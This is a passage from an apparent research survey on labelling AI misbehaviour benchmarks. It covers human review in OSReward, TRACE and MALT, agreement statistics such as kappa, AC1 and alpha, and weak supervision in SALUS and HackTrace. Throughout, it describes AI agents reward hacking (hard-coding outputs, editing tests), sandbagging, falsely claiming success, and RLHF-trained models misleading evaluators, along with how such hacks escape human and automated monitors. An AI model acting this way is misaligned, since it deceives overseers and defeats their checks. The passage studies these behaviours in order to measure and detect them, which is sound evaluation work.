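Removing cases that annotators disagree on makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. Sun and colleagues instead kept 284 difficult runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, as a separate hard set. The best of the 27 models they tested as judges, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all runs but only 69.7% of the hard ones. That works out to about 97% on the other 735 runs, so the task would have looked nearly solved without the hard set.

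Having three annotators label each transcript helps much less if they make the same mistakes. If each annotator independently misses 20% of hacks, a majority vote misses about 10%. If a persuasive closing message fools all three on the same transcripts, the vote still misses 20%. Unanimous errors also never reach a senior reviewer who sees only the disagreements. When Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 candidates for their hard set, they found 18 wrong labels. The other 646 runs did not get this check, though they were probably easier to label.

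The whole process took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per run. That includes the reviews, so each of the three readings averaged at most about 14 minutes, for runs of up to 100 steps. People can't label a whole training run this way. Even at one minute per answer, labeling the million answers in one of Wong and colleagues' experimental conditions would take nearly 17,000 hours.

### Human review in TRACE and MALT

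"Human-verified" can mean several things. For TRACE, a language model wrote the transcripts, including all tool outputs, to illustrate chosen hacks or honest work. The three engineers rated the transcripts' realism and reviewed the hack labels by judging whether a hack was present, which type it was and how hard it was to detect.

The engineers accepted about 81% of the transcripts. Deshpande and colleagues dropped the rejected ones and those with high disagreement, leaving 517, of which 249 are benign. The engineers rejected subjective hacks, such as deliberately inefficient code, more often, so the benchmark probably has fewer borderline cases than the original pool.

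The dataset also favours hacks that a reader can recognise, because the writing model was instructed to produce hacks that careful analysis could detect, and automatic checks screened the transcripts for detectability before the engineers saw them. The instructions for the realism rating described the items as "synthetic reward hack trajectories". An engineer who expects a hack may be more likely to find one, although nearly half of the final set is benign.

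The amount of human review varies across the transcripts in MALT. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them, judged 1,014 to be benign and found a behaviour of interest in 1,676. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign and estimates that about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, are wrong. That is several times the number of unprompted examples of reward hacking in MALT, which is 103. METR therefore tests its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

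To build MALT, METR searched existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from automatic classifiers, and people then checked the reward hacks this search found. The reviewers could remove false alarms but could not recover hacks that the search missed, so a monitor's recall on MALT may be too optimistic for hacks with ordinary scores and no suspicious words. METR also warns that its label frequencies do not estimate how often models misbehave.

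Most of the positive examples were prompted. In 1,505 transcripts, METR had told the model to misbehave, mainly by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The model's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, so METR used another model to edit the mentions out. In one case, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The model did sabotage the task, but someone reading the edited reasoning would misunderstand why.

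### Why people tend to date onset late

People tend to notice misbehaviour by its effects, which may appear well after the behaviour starts. Wang, Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent that reschedules a meeting without confirming the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. The failure begins when the agent skips the confirmation, but nothing on the screen shows the omission, so an annotator is more likely to mark the message, or even the complaint that follows, as the start of the failure.

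MisActBench's guideline could add to the delay because its default is to label a suspicious action aligned if it has a plausible excuse. If the first two suspicious actions have plausible excuses and the third has none, the third is the first to be labeled misaligned. The labeled onset is then late, even though each label follows the guideline. Annotators could reduce this bias by rereading the transcript backwards from the harm, although hindsight may then make innocent early actions look suspicious.

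The delay is hard to measure on natural transcripts because nobody knows the true onset. When researchers plant violations, as in *StepShield*, they can compare the planted step with the step that annotators mark. An average signed distance, like *StepShield*'s Intervention Gap, would show the delay better than its Early Intervention Rate, which does not penalize short delays.

Small declines in quality during training are also difficult to detect without a large sample. Suppose people prefer the trained model's answer over a fixed alternative in 60% of comparisons at one checkpoint and 55% at the next. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, each checkpoint needs about 1,500 comparisons. With only 50 at each, the decline would usually go undetected until later in training, when it had become much larger.

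### An early warning three checkpoints ahead

The choice of human reference matters a great deal for detectors meant to give early warning. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports that its detector gives a warning a median of three checkpoints before people notice a decline.

Their main experiment trained language models on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, handling unsafe requests and writing long answers to questions, with citations. Combining these tasks with two model sizes, two training methods and two judge models gave 32 conditions, each sampled at ten checkpoints. Three people rated 1,200 pairs of responses, 300 per task, and at least two had to agree on a label.

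The stress test rewrites an answer in five ways that change its format but keep its content, and in five ways that change the content but keep the format. It then measures how far the judge's score falls in each case. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the test computes

G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

and flags an answer when G exceeds a threshold, usually 0.6. In one legitimate answer, the format effect was 0.08 and the content effect was 0.15, so G was about 0.35. In a flagged answer, full of headings and repetitive bullet points, nearly all of the advantage came from format. The judge gave it 8.2 out of 10, while people gave it 5.1. The full detector combines this test with two others, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's.

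The paper's headline figures, 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, are the same as those for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere, the paper reports 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full detector on the same 1,200 items. These lower figures are more credible because they are close to the average of the eight combinations. In a separate experiment on games and simulated robots, three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, and a related detector reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall.

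The lead of three checkpoints is much less convincing. Akter and colleagues define a noticeable decline as the point where the human win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model's response, falls below 50%. Suppose the win rate at successive checkpoints is 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 48%. Quality starts falling at the second checkpoint, but the decline doesn't count as noticeable until the fifth. A detector that fires at the second checkpoint therefore gets a lead of three, even though quality is already falling by then.

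The alarms that the paper describes in detail came from the correlation detector, which depends on human ratings. It raised them at checkpoint 4 with one judge and checkpoint 3 with the other. The warning was therefore already present in people's judgements before their win rate crossed the threshold. Both alarms also conflict with the paper's protocol, which reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms before the sixth. Moving an alarm from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 6 would cut its lead from three checkpoints to one.

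The human reference may be noisy too. If the 1,200 pairs are the only human labels and are spread evenly, each checkpoint in each condition has fewer than four pairs. Even with four pairs, a win rate can only change in steps of 25 percentage points. The study is reasonable evidence that changing an answer's format can expose some gaming, but it doesn't show that the detector identifies a decline before people could.

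### Answers that training has made convincing

The bullet points in that example did not fool people, but an answer that training has optimised to persuade them might. Akter and colleagues could not test this with their main labels because they used people's preferences as the standard, so an answer that fooled both the judge and the raters would count as a genuine improvement.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used tasks with known correct answers so that they could check human evaluators' judgments. They trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then asked evaluators to judge the models' answers within three to ten minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18.3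 points on programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators had written.

That study used models that are now old and gave people little time, so its percentages do not apply to current systems. In the more recent *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues report that the runs in their hard set briefly fooled even trained annotators, who could read every screenshot, action and thought. Seventy per cent of these runs are failures, and many end with the agent falsely claiming success.

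This is weaker evidence about training than Wen and colleagues' experiment, because nobody trained the *OSReward* agents against these annotators and the hard set consists mostly of runs on which people disagreed. But it shows that a false report of success can still mislead careful readers in 2026.

People often reply that better conditions would produce better labels, and *OSReward* partly supports this. Its senior reviewers settled most of the cases on which annotators disagreed, and a further review found wrong labels. Extra time should help annotators catch hacks that take half an hour to find. Expert reviewers can recognise a suspicious method, and tools let them test it. With access to the finished program, an annotator could enter a 40-kilogram parcel and see the wrong price, whatever the agent claims in its closing message.

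These improvements have limits. TRACE's tool outputs are invented, so annotators have no working program to run. The faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' study show that tools help only if the reviewer thinks of the right test. A reviewer with a complete set of tests could catch those programs, but the label would then come largely from an oracle.

### Recognisable and hidden misbehaviour

Some misbehaviour leaves no evidence that even an expert could find. METR found no sandbagging when it searched its existing transcripts, so it had to prompt models to produce examples. Sandbagging may still have occurred, since some of it, as METR notes, is probably undetectable from transcripts.

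If two agents make the same arithmetic error, one by accident and one on purpose, and their visible reasoning is identical, an annotator has no grounds for labeling the two transcripts differently. Adding more annotators does not help. Telling the errors apart requires other evidence, such as the instructions each agent received or its performance on the same problem when it had no reason to fail.

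Human labels can support a claim about what informed people recognise as misbehaviour, given a stated definition and stated evidence, but not a claim about all misbehaviour. Suppose 100 transcripts contain hacks and annotators recognise 60 of them. A detector with 90% recall on the human labels catches 54 of those 60, but it might catch any number of the other 40. Its true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, and every hack it catches that the annotators missed counts as a false alarm.

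A benchmark's builders can estimate part of this gap by planting hacks in some of the transcripts they give annotators and publishing the share that the annotators find. That share applies only to hacks like the planted ones, so the builders should include some that leave very little trace.

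## Measuring whether annotators agree

When several people label the same transcripts, a benchmark's builders can check how often the labels match. Most papers report agreement as a single number, such as MisActBench's kappa of 0.84. The meaning of such a number depends on which statistic the builders computed and on how rare the misbehaviour is.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that both annotators label the same way. Suppose two annotators read 100 of the parcel agent's transcripts.

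| | Second annotator: bad | Second annotator: clean |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: bad | 2 | 2 |
| First annotator: clean | 2 | 94 |

The two annotators agree on 96 of the 100 transcripts, but they could come close to that without reading any of them. Each annotator labels 4% of the transcripts "bad". If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, we would expect them to both choose "clean" on 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of transcripts and both choose "bad" on 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%, for a total expected agreement of 92.32%.

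Cohen's kappa, introduced in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), measures how far the annotators got beyond this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the table, κ = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.48. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the level expected by chance and negative when it is below that level. A kappa of 0.48 therefore means that these annotators' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

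### Why rare misbehaviour lowers kappa

Suppose the annotators label a different set of 100 transcripts. Both label 48 "bad" and 48 "clean", and they disagree on the other four, with each annotator again calling two of them "bad". Raw agreement is still 96%, but each annotator uses each label half the time, so expected agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.92.

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) called this kind of result a paradox. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme case, in which two raters both say "positive" for 118 of 125 people and disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of people, yet Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but pools the two raters' label rates, is −0.03. Gwet considers this a failure of the statistic, since he would expect raters who agree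 so often to count as reliable.

He traces the problem to prevalence, which here is the share of transcripts that are bad. Suppose each annotator is right equally often on bad and clean transcripts, and their mistakes are independent. Prevalence then affects their kappa but not their raw agreement. Two annotators who are each right 98% of the time agree on about 96% of transcripts. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.92 if half of the transcripts are bad and 0.48 if only 2% are. The same two people, working equally carefully, could therefore produce both of the invented results above.

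Gwet's alternative, called AC1, changes the correction for chance. He assumes that annotators guess on some items, as if flipping a coin, and label the rest correctly. Agreement by chance can happen only where someone guesses. Nobody can see which labels were guesses, so he estimates their share from how evenly the annotators use the two labels. If π is the average share of "bad" labels, then

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

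AC1 is 0.96 for the collection with few bad transcripts and 0.92 for the balanced one.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend kappa's tendency to fall when one label dominates, which Gwet wanted to remove. High raw agreement is easier to reach in that case, so they think a measure of agreement beyond chance ought to fall. They also point out that AC1 corrects for chance agreement with 2π(1 − π), which is an odd choice because it is the rate at which two independent annotators would *disagree*. As a result, AC1 can be high even when the annotators' labels are independent. If each annotator labels a random 4% of transcripts "bad", kappa is 0 and AC1 is 0.92. In one of the paper's examples, two annotators disagree as much as their label rates allow, and AC1 is still 0.76.

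Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke give this little weight, because Gwet measured the bias against a "true" reliability defined by his own model of guessing.

For a misbehaviour benchmark, Vach and Gerke have the better case. If the annotators who are right 98% of the time label 100 transcripts, two of which are hacks, each will usually catch both hacks but also mislabel about two of the 98 clean transcripts. About half of the "bad" labels will then be wrong, compared with about 2% in the balanced collection. Kappa falls from 0.92 to 0.48 because the labels are a much worse guide to which transcripts are hacks, and an AC1 of 0.96 would hide this. Gwet is still right that a low kappa doesn't prove that annotators were careless. His analysis also shows why one can't rank two benchmarks' annotators by kappa if misbehaviour is more common in one benchmark than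 in the other.

Kappa is also unstable when misbehaviour is rare. In the first table, it depends on the six transcripts that at least one annotator called bad. If one annotator changed a single label, kappa could rise to 0.65 or fall to 0.26. The same change in the balanced collection would move it by only about 0.02. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts alongside kappa. Readers can then see that the second annotator confirmed only two of the four transcripts that the first annotator flagged.

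### Ordered labels, larger teams and missing labels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. This is too crude for a scale such as "absent", "emerging" and "dominant", where confusing the first label with the last is much worse than confusing neighbours. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit. Written in terms of disagreement, it is

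weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

The weight is often the squared distance between the labels, so on a three-level scale a disagreement between adjacent labels has a weight of 1 and a disagreement between the two extremes has a weight of 4. Suppose two annotators label ten outputs. Both choose "absent" for four and "dominant" for another four. On the remaining two, the first annotator chooses "absent" once and "dominant" once, while the second chooses "emerging" both times. Ordinary kappa is 0.67, but weighted kappa is 0.89. If the second annotator had instead chosen the opposite extreme each time, both kappas would be 0.60.

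Cohen's kappa also compares only two annotators. With a larger team, one option is to compute it for every pair and take the average. Another is the statistic that Fleiss published in 1971, usually called Fleiss' kappa, although Gwet notes that it extends Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, with these ingredients:

- Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items.
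- Expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels given.

Suppose three annotators label ten transcripts. They unanimously call six clean and two bad, and split two to one on the other two, once in each direction. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so observed agreement is (8 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 10 = 0.87. Nine of the 30 labels are "bad", so expected agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Fleiss' kappa is about 0.68.

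MisActBench's 0.84 is a Fleiss' kappa from three annotators. Ning and colleagues had them label each action as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, but do not say whether they calculated kappa from all four labels or only from aligned versus misaligned. The choice probably makes little difference. If the annotators used the labels in roughly the proportions of the finished dataset, a kappa of 0.84 means that, on average, two annotators chose the same label for about 90% of actions with four labels, or about 92% with two.

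The share of misaligned actions in the benchmark matters more. It is about 44%, close to the 50% at which kappa is highest for a given error rate. By Gwet's formula, annotators with the same error rate would have a kappa of only about 0.3 on a collection where 2% of actions are misaligned. The published kappa is good evidence about this dataset's labels, but we shouldn't expect the same annotators to match it on ordinary agent logs.

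Krippendorff's alpha covers all of these situations with one formula. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between two labels for the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared distance between any two labels in the dataset. The user chooses how to measure distance. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For numbers on an interval scale, such as step numbers, it is the difference between them. For ranks, it depends on how many labels lie between the two.

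Annotators may also skip items. An item with only one label is left out of the calculation because that label can't be compared with another. The other items count in proportion to the number of labels they have. This is useful when a large team divides up a collection.

The choice of distance can noticeably change alpha. In Krippendorff's example, four observers label 12 items from 1 to 5, with seven labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as interval numbers. Readers therefore need to know which distance a paper used before they can interpret its alpha.

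### What "almost perfect" means

Ning and colleagues describe their kappa of 0.84 as near-perfect agreement, and Felicia and colleagues use the same phrase for *StepShield*'s 0.82. The wording echoes a scale in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). On that scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

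Landis and Koch offered these names to help discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They had not tested how accurate labels with a kappa of 0.81 would be, or whether such labels would be good enough for any particular purpose.

The names are also misleading when prevalence varies. The two invented collections above get "moderate" and "almost perfect", although the same annotators could have produced both. Switching coefficients can also change the name. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") on the same diagnoses. Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1 because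 AC1 is usually higher than kappa.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, gives the more sensible advice that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. Labels far too noisy to rank two detectors one percentage point apart can still be good enough for a benchmark meant to separate a useless detector from a good one.

### Agreement on when misbehaviour began

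An onset label is the number of the first bad step in a transcript. If an agreement measure treats these labels as unordered categories, it counts a one-step difference between annotators as heavily as a ten-step difference.

| Transcript | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 17 | 6 |

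The second annotator is always one step later than the first. The third matches the first on four transcripts but is ten steps early on the last one. Which of the two agrees better with the first depends on the measure.

| Agreement with the first annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Same step | 0% | 80% |
| Within one step | 100% | 80% |
| Alpha, steps as unordered categories | 0.00 | 0.78 |
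| Alpha, steps as interval numbers | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Exact agreement is the right standard when the label must identify which action to block, since an alarm one step late comes after the damage. Agreement within a tolerance is enough when the label only has to show a person which part of a long transcript to read, though it counts a two-step miss and a ten-step miss as the same failure. Interval alpha accounts for the size of each miss, but it squares the distance, so one ten-step miss weighs as much as a hundred one-step misses.

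Interval alpha also depends on how widely the onsets are spread, much as kappa depends on prevalence. If the first annotator's onsets were 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the second annotator were still one step later every time, alpha would be 0.80 instead of 0.98, because the one-step gaps would be larger relative to the differences between transcripts. Alpha also doesn't show that the second annotator is consistently late. The average signed difference, which is +1 step here, does show this, and it is easier to interpret because it is in steps.

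This calculation can't include transcripts that only one annotator flagged. If one annotator marks step 7 and the other thinks the transcript is clean, there is no second step number to subtract. The builder can report agreement on whether misbehaviour occurred, then agreement on timing for the transcripts that both annotators flagged. The timing figure will tend to overstate agreement, because the transcripts where annotators disagree about whether misbehaviour occurred are probably also the ones where its timing is hardest to judge.

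### *StepShield*'s kappa of 0.82

Felicia and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the divergence step in *StepShield*. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, but they had four. They may have averaged the kappas for the six possible pairs, assigned two people to each transcript, compared each person's labels with the planted label, or used Fleiss' kappa and mislabeled it. They don't specify which in the main text or the appendix on quality checks. Most of these methods would probably give similar numbers, but comparing with the planted label would measure accuracy instead of agreement between annotators.

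It is also unclear whether the 0.82 gives partial credit for near misses, and this matters more. The transcripts have between 3 and 20 steps, with every length equally likely, and the planted step is equally likely to be any step from the second to the second-to-last. Two planted steps drawn at random therefore have the same position about 10% of the time. If the 0.82 is an ordinary kappa, the annotators chose the same step in about 84% of rogue transcripts. If it is a kappa with squared-distance weights, their choices typically differed by about 2.4 steps (the root mean square). The Early Intervention Rate gives credit only within a four-step window, so a difference of that size could change many detectors' results.

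The paper mentions no weights, so it probably used the ordinary version. In that case the agreement is good, although the annotators could be one step or ten apart on the other 16% of choices.

If the kappa covers the flagged transcripts together with the sample of unflagged ones, hard cases are over-represented, and agreement on the whole collection may be higher than the kappa suggests. But the appendix does not mention hiding the planted step from these four reviewers. If they could see it, some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestion.

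The separate test with three security engineers is cleaner because the engineers did not know the planted steps. Their individual Early Intervention Rates were 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94. These rates compare each engineer with the label, so they do not measure agreement between annotators either.

### CHERRL's blinded audit

Wang and colleagues calculated CHERRL's reference onsets from scores and text-matching rules, then ran an audit to see whether people could reliably recognise the shortcuts around those onsets. Five of the authors labelled 120 responses from four of the six runs in which hacking occurred. Each run supplied ten responses from before the reference onset, ten from around it and ten from after it.

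The annotators first practised on a separate set of examples. In the audit, they saw the responses in random order, each with its prompt, the task type and a definition of the shortcut. They did not see the training step, the period, the reward, the reference onset, any detector's prediction or one another's labels. They scored each response 0 if the shortcut was absent, 1 if it was weak or occasional, and 2 if it was a stable, dominant part of the response.

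| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairwise exact agreement, averaged over ten pairs | 85.1% |
| Cohen's kappa with squared-distance weights, averaged over ten pairs | 0.874 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for ranks | 0.897 |
| All five annotators agree | 85 of 120 (70.8%) |
| At least four agree | 101 of 120 (84.2%) |
| At least three agree | 120 of 120 |

Of the 35 responses without unanimous labels, 16 received a mix of 0s and 1s, 18 received a mix of 1s and 2s, and only one received both a 0 and a 2.

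This audit is careful and unusually complete in its reporting. Wang and colleagues name each statistic and its weights, and they show where the disagreements fall. The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because a majority was guaranteed for 34 of the 35 disputed responses. In each of those, five people chose between two neighbouring labels, so at least three had to agree.

The results show that people who know which shortcut to look for can usually agree on how strongly it appears in a single response. The audit did not test whether they would agree on the onset, because nobody chose a training step or saw responses in the order the model produced them. Someone monitoring a real run would also have to discover the shortcut first. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the reference onsets as absolute human ground truth.

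The pattern of disagreement suggests that choosing an onset would be harder. Dating the start of a shortcut means deciding when "absent" becomes "emerging" or when "emerging" becomes "dominant", and the annotators disagreed about both boundaries. The disputed responses probably cluster around the onset, where weak examples should be most common, but the published figures do not separate responses from before, around and after it. Clear cases from well before and well after the onset could be raising the average agreement.

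A direct test would be to give several people the log of each run, without naming the shortcut, and ask each for a step number. The average difference in steps would be a much more informative summary of their answers than interval alpha. CHERRL's six reference onsets range from step 68 to step 478, so if one person gave those steps and another always answered 50 steps later, alpha would still be 0.96.

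### Errors that annotators share

When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong. In the invented collections, they disagree on 4% of transcripts, so their average error rate must be at least 2%. If their mistakes are independent, they will rarely both be wrong about the same transcript, and their average error rate is only slightly above 2%. High agreement therefore puts a fairly tight limit on random labelling errors, such as a misread line or a misclick.

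Agreement does not limit how many errors the annotators share. In the balanced collection, both annotators call 48 transcripts clean. Suppose 20 of those are hacks in which the agent hard-coded the price for a 25-kilogram parcel, and neither annotator noticed. Raw agreement is still 96% and kappa is still 0.92, but both annotators missed the same 20 of roughly 70 hacks.

Krippendorff distinguishes the reproducibility of a coding process from its accuracy against a trusted standard. In *StepShield*, a planted step can serve as that standard.

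MisActBench has no such standard, and its rule of preferring "aligned" in doubtful cases could produce shared errors. The rule probably raised agreement by settling those cases in advance. When it gives the wrong label, all three annotators make the same error, which counts as agreement in kappa. Having a second group relabel a sample without the rule would show how many labels depend on it.

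## Labels inferred from weak supervision

Annotators who agree with each other can still share the same errors. Weak supervision relies on agreement even more, because it estimates each noisy source's accuracy from its agreement with the others. But it can label far more transcripts than people could read.

### From votes to probabilities

The builder starts by writing the labelling functions. For the parcel agent, these are a rule that looks for a changed test file, a rule that looks for unchanged pricing code, and a language-model judge. A function should abstain when it has no evidence, as the test-file rule would on a program that has no tests.

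Running every function on every transcript produces a table of votes. A statistical model called the label model then estimates each function's accuracy from how the functions agree and disagree, without any true labels. It weights the votes by those accuracies and calculates the probability that each transcript contains a hack. The builder can publish the probabilities, turn them into yes-or-no labels, or train a classifier on the transcripts whose probabilities are closest to 0 or 1.

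The idea of inferring labels from weak supervision comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers clinicians who record conflicting answers about the same patients when nobody knows the right answer. The method starts with a rough guess at the true answers and uses it to calculate each clinician's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. *Snorkel* (Ratner et al., 2017) uses short programs in place of clinicians, so that one person can label a whole dataset.

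### Accuracy without an answer key

A small example shows how agreement between functions can reveal their accuracy. Suppose three functions vote on every transcript, with +1 for "hack" and −1 for "clean". The language-model judge is right 90% of the time, the test-file rule 80% and the pricing-code rule 70%. Half of the transcripts are hacks. Each function is as accurate on hacks as on clean transcripts, and its mistakes are independent of the others'.

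Let Y be the true label, also +1 or −1. A function's vote times Y is +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the average of this product is

m = 2 × accuracy − 1

This gives 0.8 for the judge, 0.6 for the test-file rule and 0.4 for the pricing-code rule. The builder can't measure these averages directly because Y is unknown, but can multiply two functions' votes, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Y cancels because Y × Y is always 1, so if the functions' mistakes are independent, the average product is one function's m times the other's.

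| Pair of functions | Average product of their votes |
|---|---|
| Judge and test-file rule | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Judge and pricing-code rule | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Test-file rule and pricing-code rule | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

The builder sees only 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, but these are enough to work backwards:

m(judge)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So m is 0.8 for the judge, which means an accuracy of 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the two rules, or accuracies of 80% and 70%.

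The square root could also be −0.8, because three functions that are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as three that are right at those rates. The label model therefore has to assume that the functions are usually better than chance. It also needs many transcripts. With only 100, the smallest product could easily come out at 0.14 instead of 0.24, and the judge's estimated accuracy would then be an impossible 102%.

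Now suppose the agent hard-codes the price of a 25-kilogram parcel. The judge notices and votes "hack". Both rules vote "clean", because the agent changed the pricing code and left the test file alone. To combine the votes, the label model starts with the odds of a hack before any votes, here 1 to 1. Each "hack" vote multiplies the odds by accuracy / (1 − accuracy), and each "clean" vote divides them by the same amount:

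odds = 1 × 9 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 0.96

This is a probability of 0.49. The two weaker functions have almost exactly cancelled out the better one.

The result also depends on how common hacks are. If only 5% of transcripts are hacks, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and the same votes give a probability of just under 5%. A unanimous "hack" vote gives 82%, and no other combination of votes reaches 50%. A builder who labels everything above 50% as a hack would then miss every hard-coded price, because the two rules never vote "hack" on those.

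### Functions that share their mistakes

The two rules in this example are not really independent, because both depend on which file the agent edited. An agent that rewrites the test usually doesn't change the pricing code, so both rules label it "hack". Neither rule flags an agent that hard-codes a price.

In the extreme case, the two rules are copies of a single function that is right 80% of the time. Together they should then count as one vote, so the odds of a hack are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 and the probability is 0.69. A label model that uses the correct accuracies but counts the copies as two independent votes gives a probability of 0.36 and labels the hack "clean".

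The result is even worse if the label model also has to estimate the accuracies. The average product of the judge's vote and each copy's vote is 0.48, while the average product of the copies' votes is 1 because they always agree. The same formula then gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the judge only 74%, so the label model would assign a probability of 100% to the hard-coded transcript being clean.

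Snorkel's label model can account for dependence between pairs of labeling functions, which helps when rules are duplicated. But no label model can detect a mistake that every function makes on the same transcripts, because the unanimous votes look like strong evidence for the wrong label.

### SALUS: 44 functions and 298 checked tasks

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) applies the full pipeline to the closely related problem of finding wrong reference answers in BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. Each task has a question in English and a reference query in SQL, a database language. A system passes if its query returns the same result as the reference query, so correct answers fail when the reference query is wrong.

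Four language models each write a query for every task. Of the 44 labelling functions, 16 compare the results of the queries, 16 compare their structure and 11 check the reference query against the wording of the question. For example, a question that begins "how many" should usually lead to a count. The remaining function casts the majority vote of the other 43. Thirty functions can vote in only one direction. For example, a function that looks for missing tables can vote "incorrect" when it finds one, but it otherwise abstains, because the absence of this error is poor evidence that the query is right.

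Snorkel's label model turns the votes into probabilities for 1,534 tasks. Zhou and colleagues keep the 250 tasks of each kind with the most confident labels and use them to train small models that predict when each of the four language models is reliable. A language model might be reliable on simple queries but not on those that join many tables. These predictions help determine the final verdict.

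To check the verdicts, two PhD students labelled 298 tasks, and two professors settled the students' disagreements. Of these, 200 are a random sample, and the other 98 are confirmed errors from tasks whose reference queries BIRD's maintainers later changed.

| Method | F1 on all 298 tasks | F1 on the random 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the four language models | 0.890 | 0.784 |
| Label model alone | 0.890 | 0.803 |
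| Full system | 0.919 | 0.855 |

With all 44 functions, the label model does no better than a simple majority vote on the full set and only slightly better on the random sample. Most of the improvement comes from the later stage, which learns when to rely on each language model.

The random sample is also the fairer test. The system makes the same 15 false alarms on both sets, but its precision is 81% on the random 200 tasks and 91% on all 298. The 98 extra tasks are all errors, so they can add correct detections but not false alarms.

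Zhou and colleagues also checked whether their functions overlap. Votes from functions of the same kind had an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.08 for functions of different kinds. They take the low figure as a sign that the different kinds provide complementary evidence. That is plausible, but correlation alone can't establish it, because accurate functions should correlate even if their mistakes are independent. In the parcel example, the correlation between the judge and the test-file rule is 0.48. A correlation near zero could also mean that some functions are barely better than chance.

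The system can miss an error that affects all its sources in the same way. It found all 14 ambiguous questions, because the four language models tend to interpret them differently. But it found only four of the seven cases where two tables that should match contain different data, because all four models query the same flawed tables and their answers often agree.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the reference queries in BIRD's November 2025 version are wrong (95% interval: 30% to 43%). The estimate uses the system's verdicts on all 1,534 tasks, corrected for its mistakes using 200 human-labelled tasks. The interval is wide mainly because the correction relies on only those 200 tasks.

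### HackTrace: one judge and a rule for the rest

A builder can also skip the label model, use one strong language model to judge most of the transcripts, and label the rest with a fixed rule. The builder then has to determine the language model's accuracy another way, because there is no label model to estimate it.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 173,561 transcripts this way. In each one, Qwen3-8B has up to three attempts at a programming puzzle. In some, it can edit both its solution and the visible tests. In the others, the tests are read-only, but it can still cheat by copying the expected outputs into its solution.

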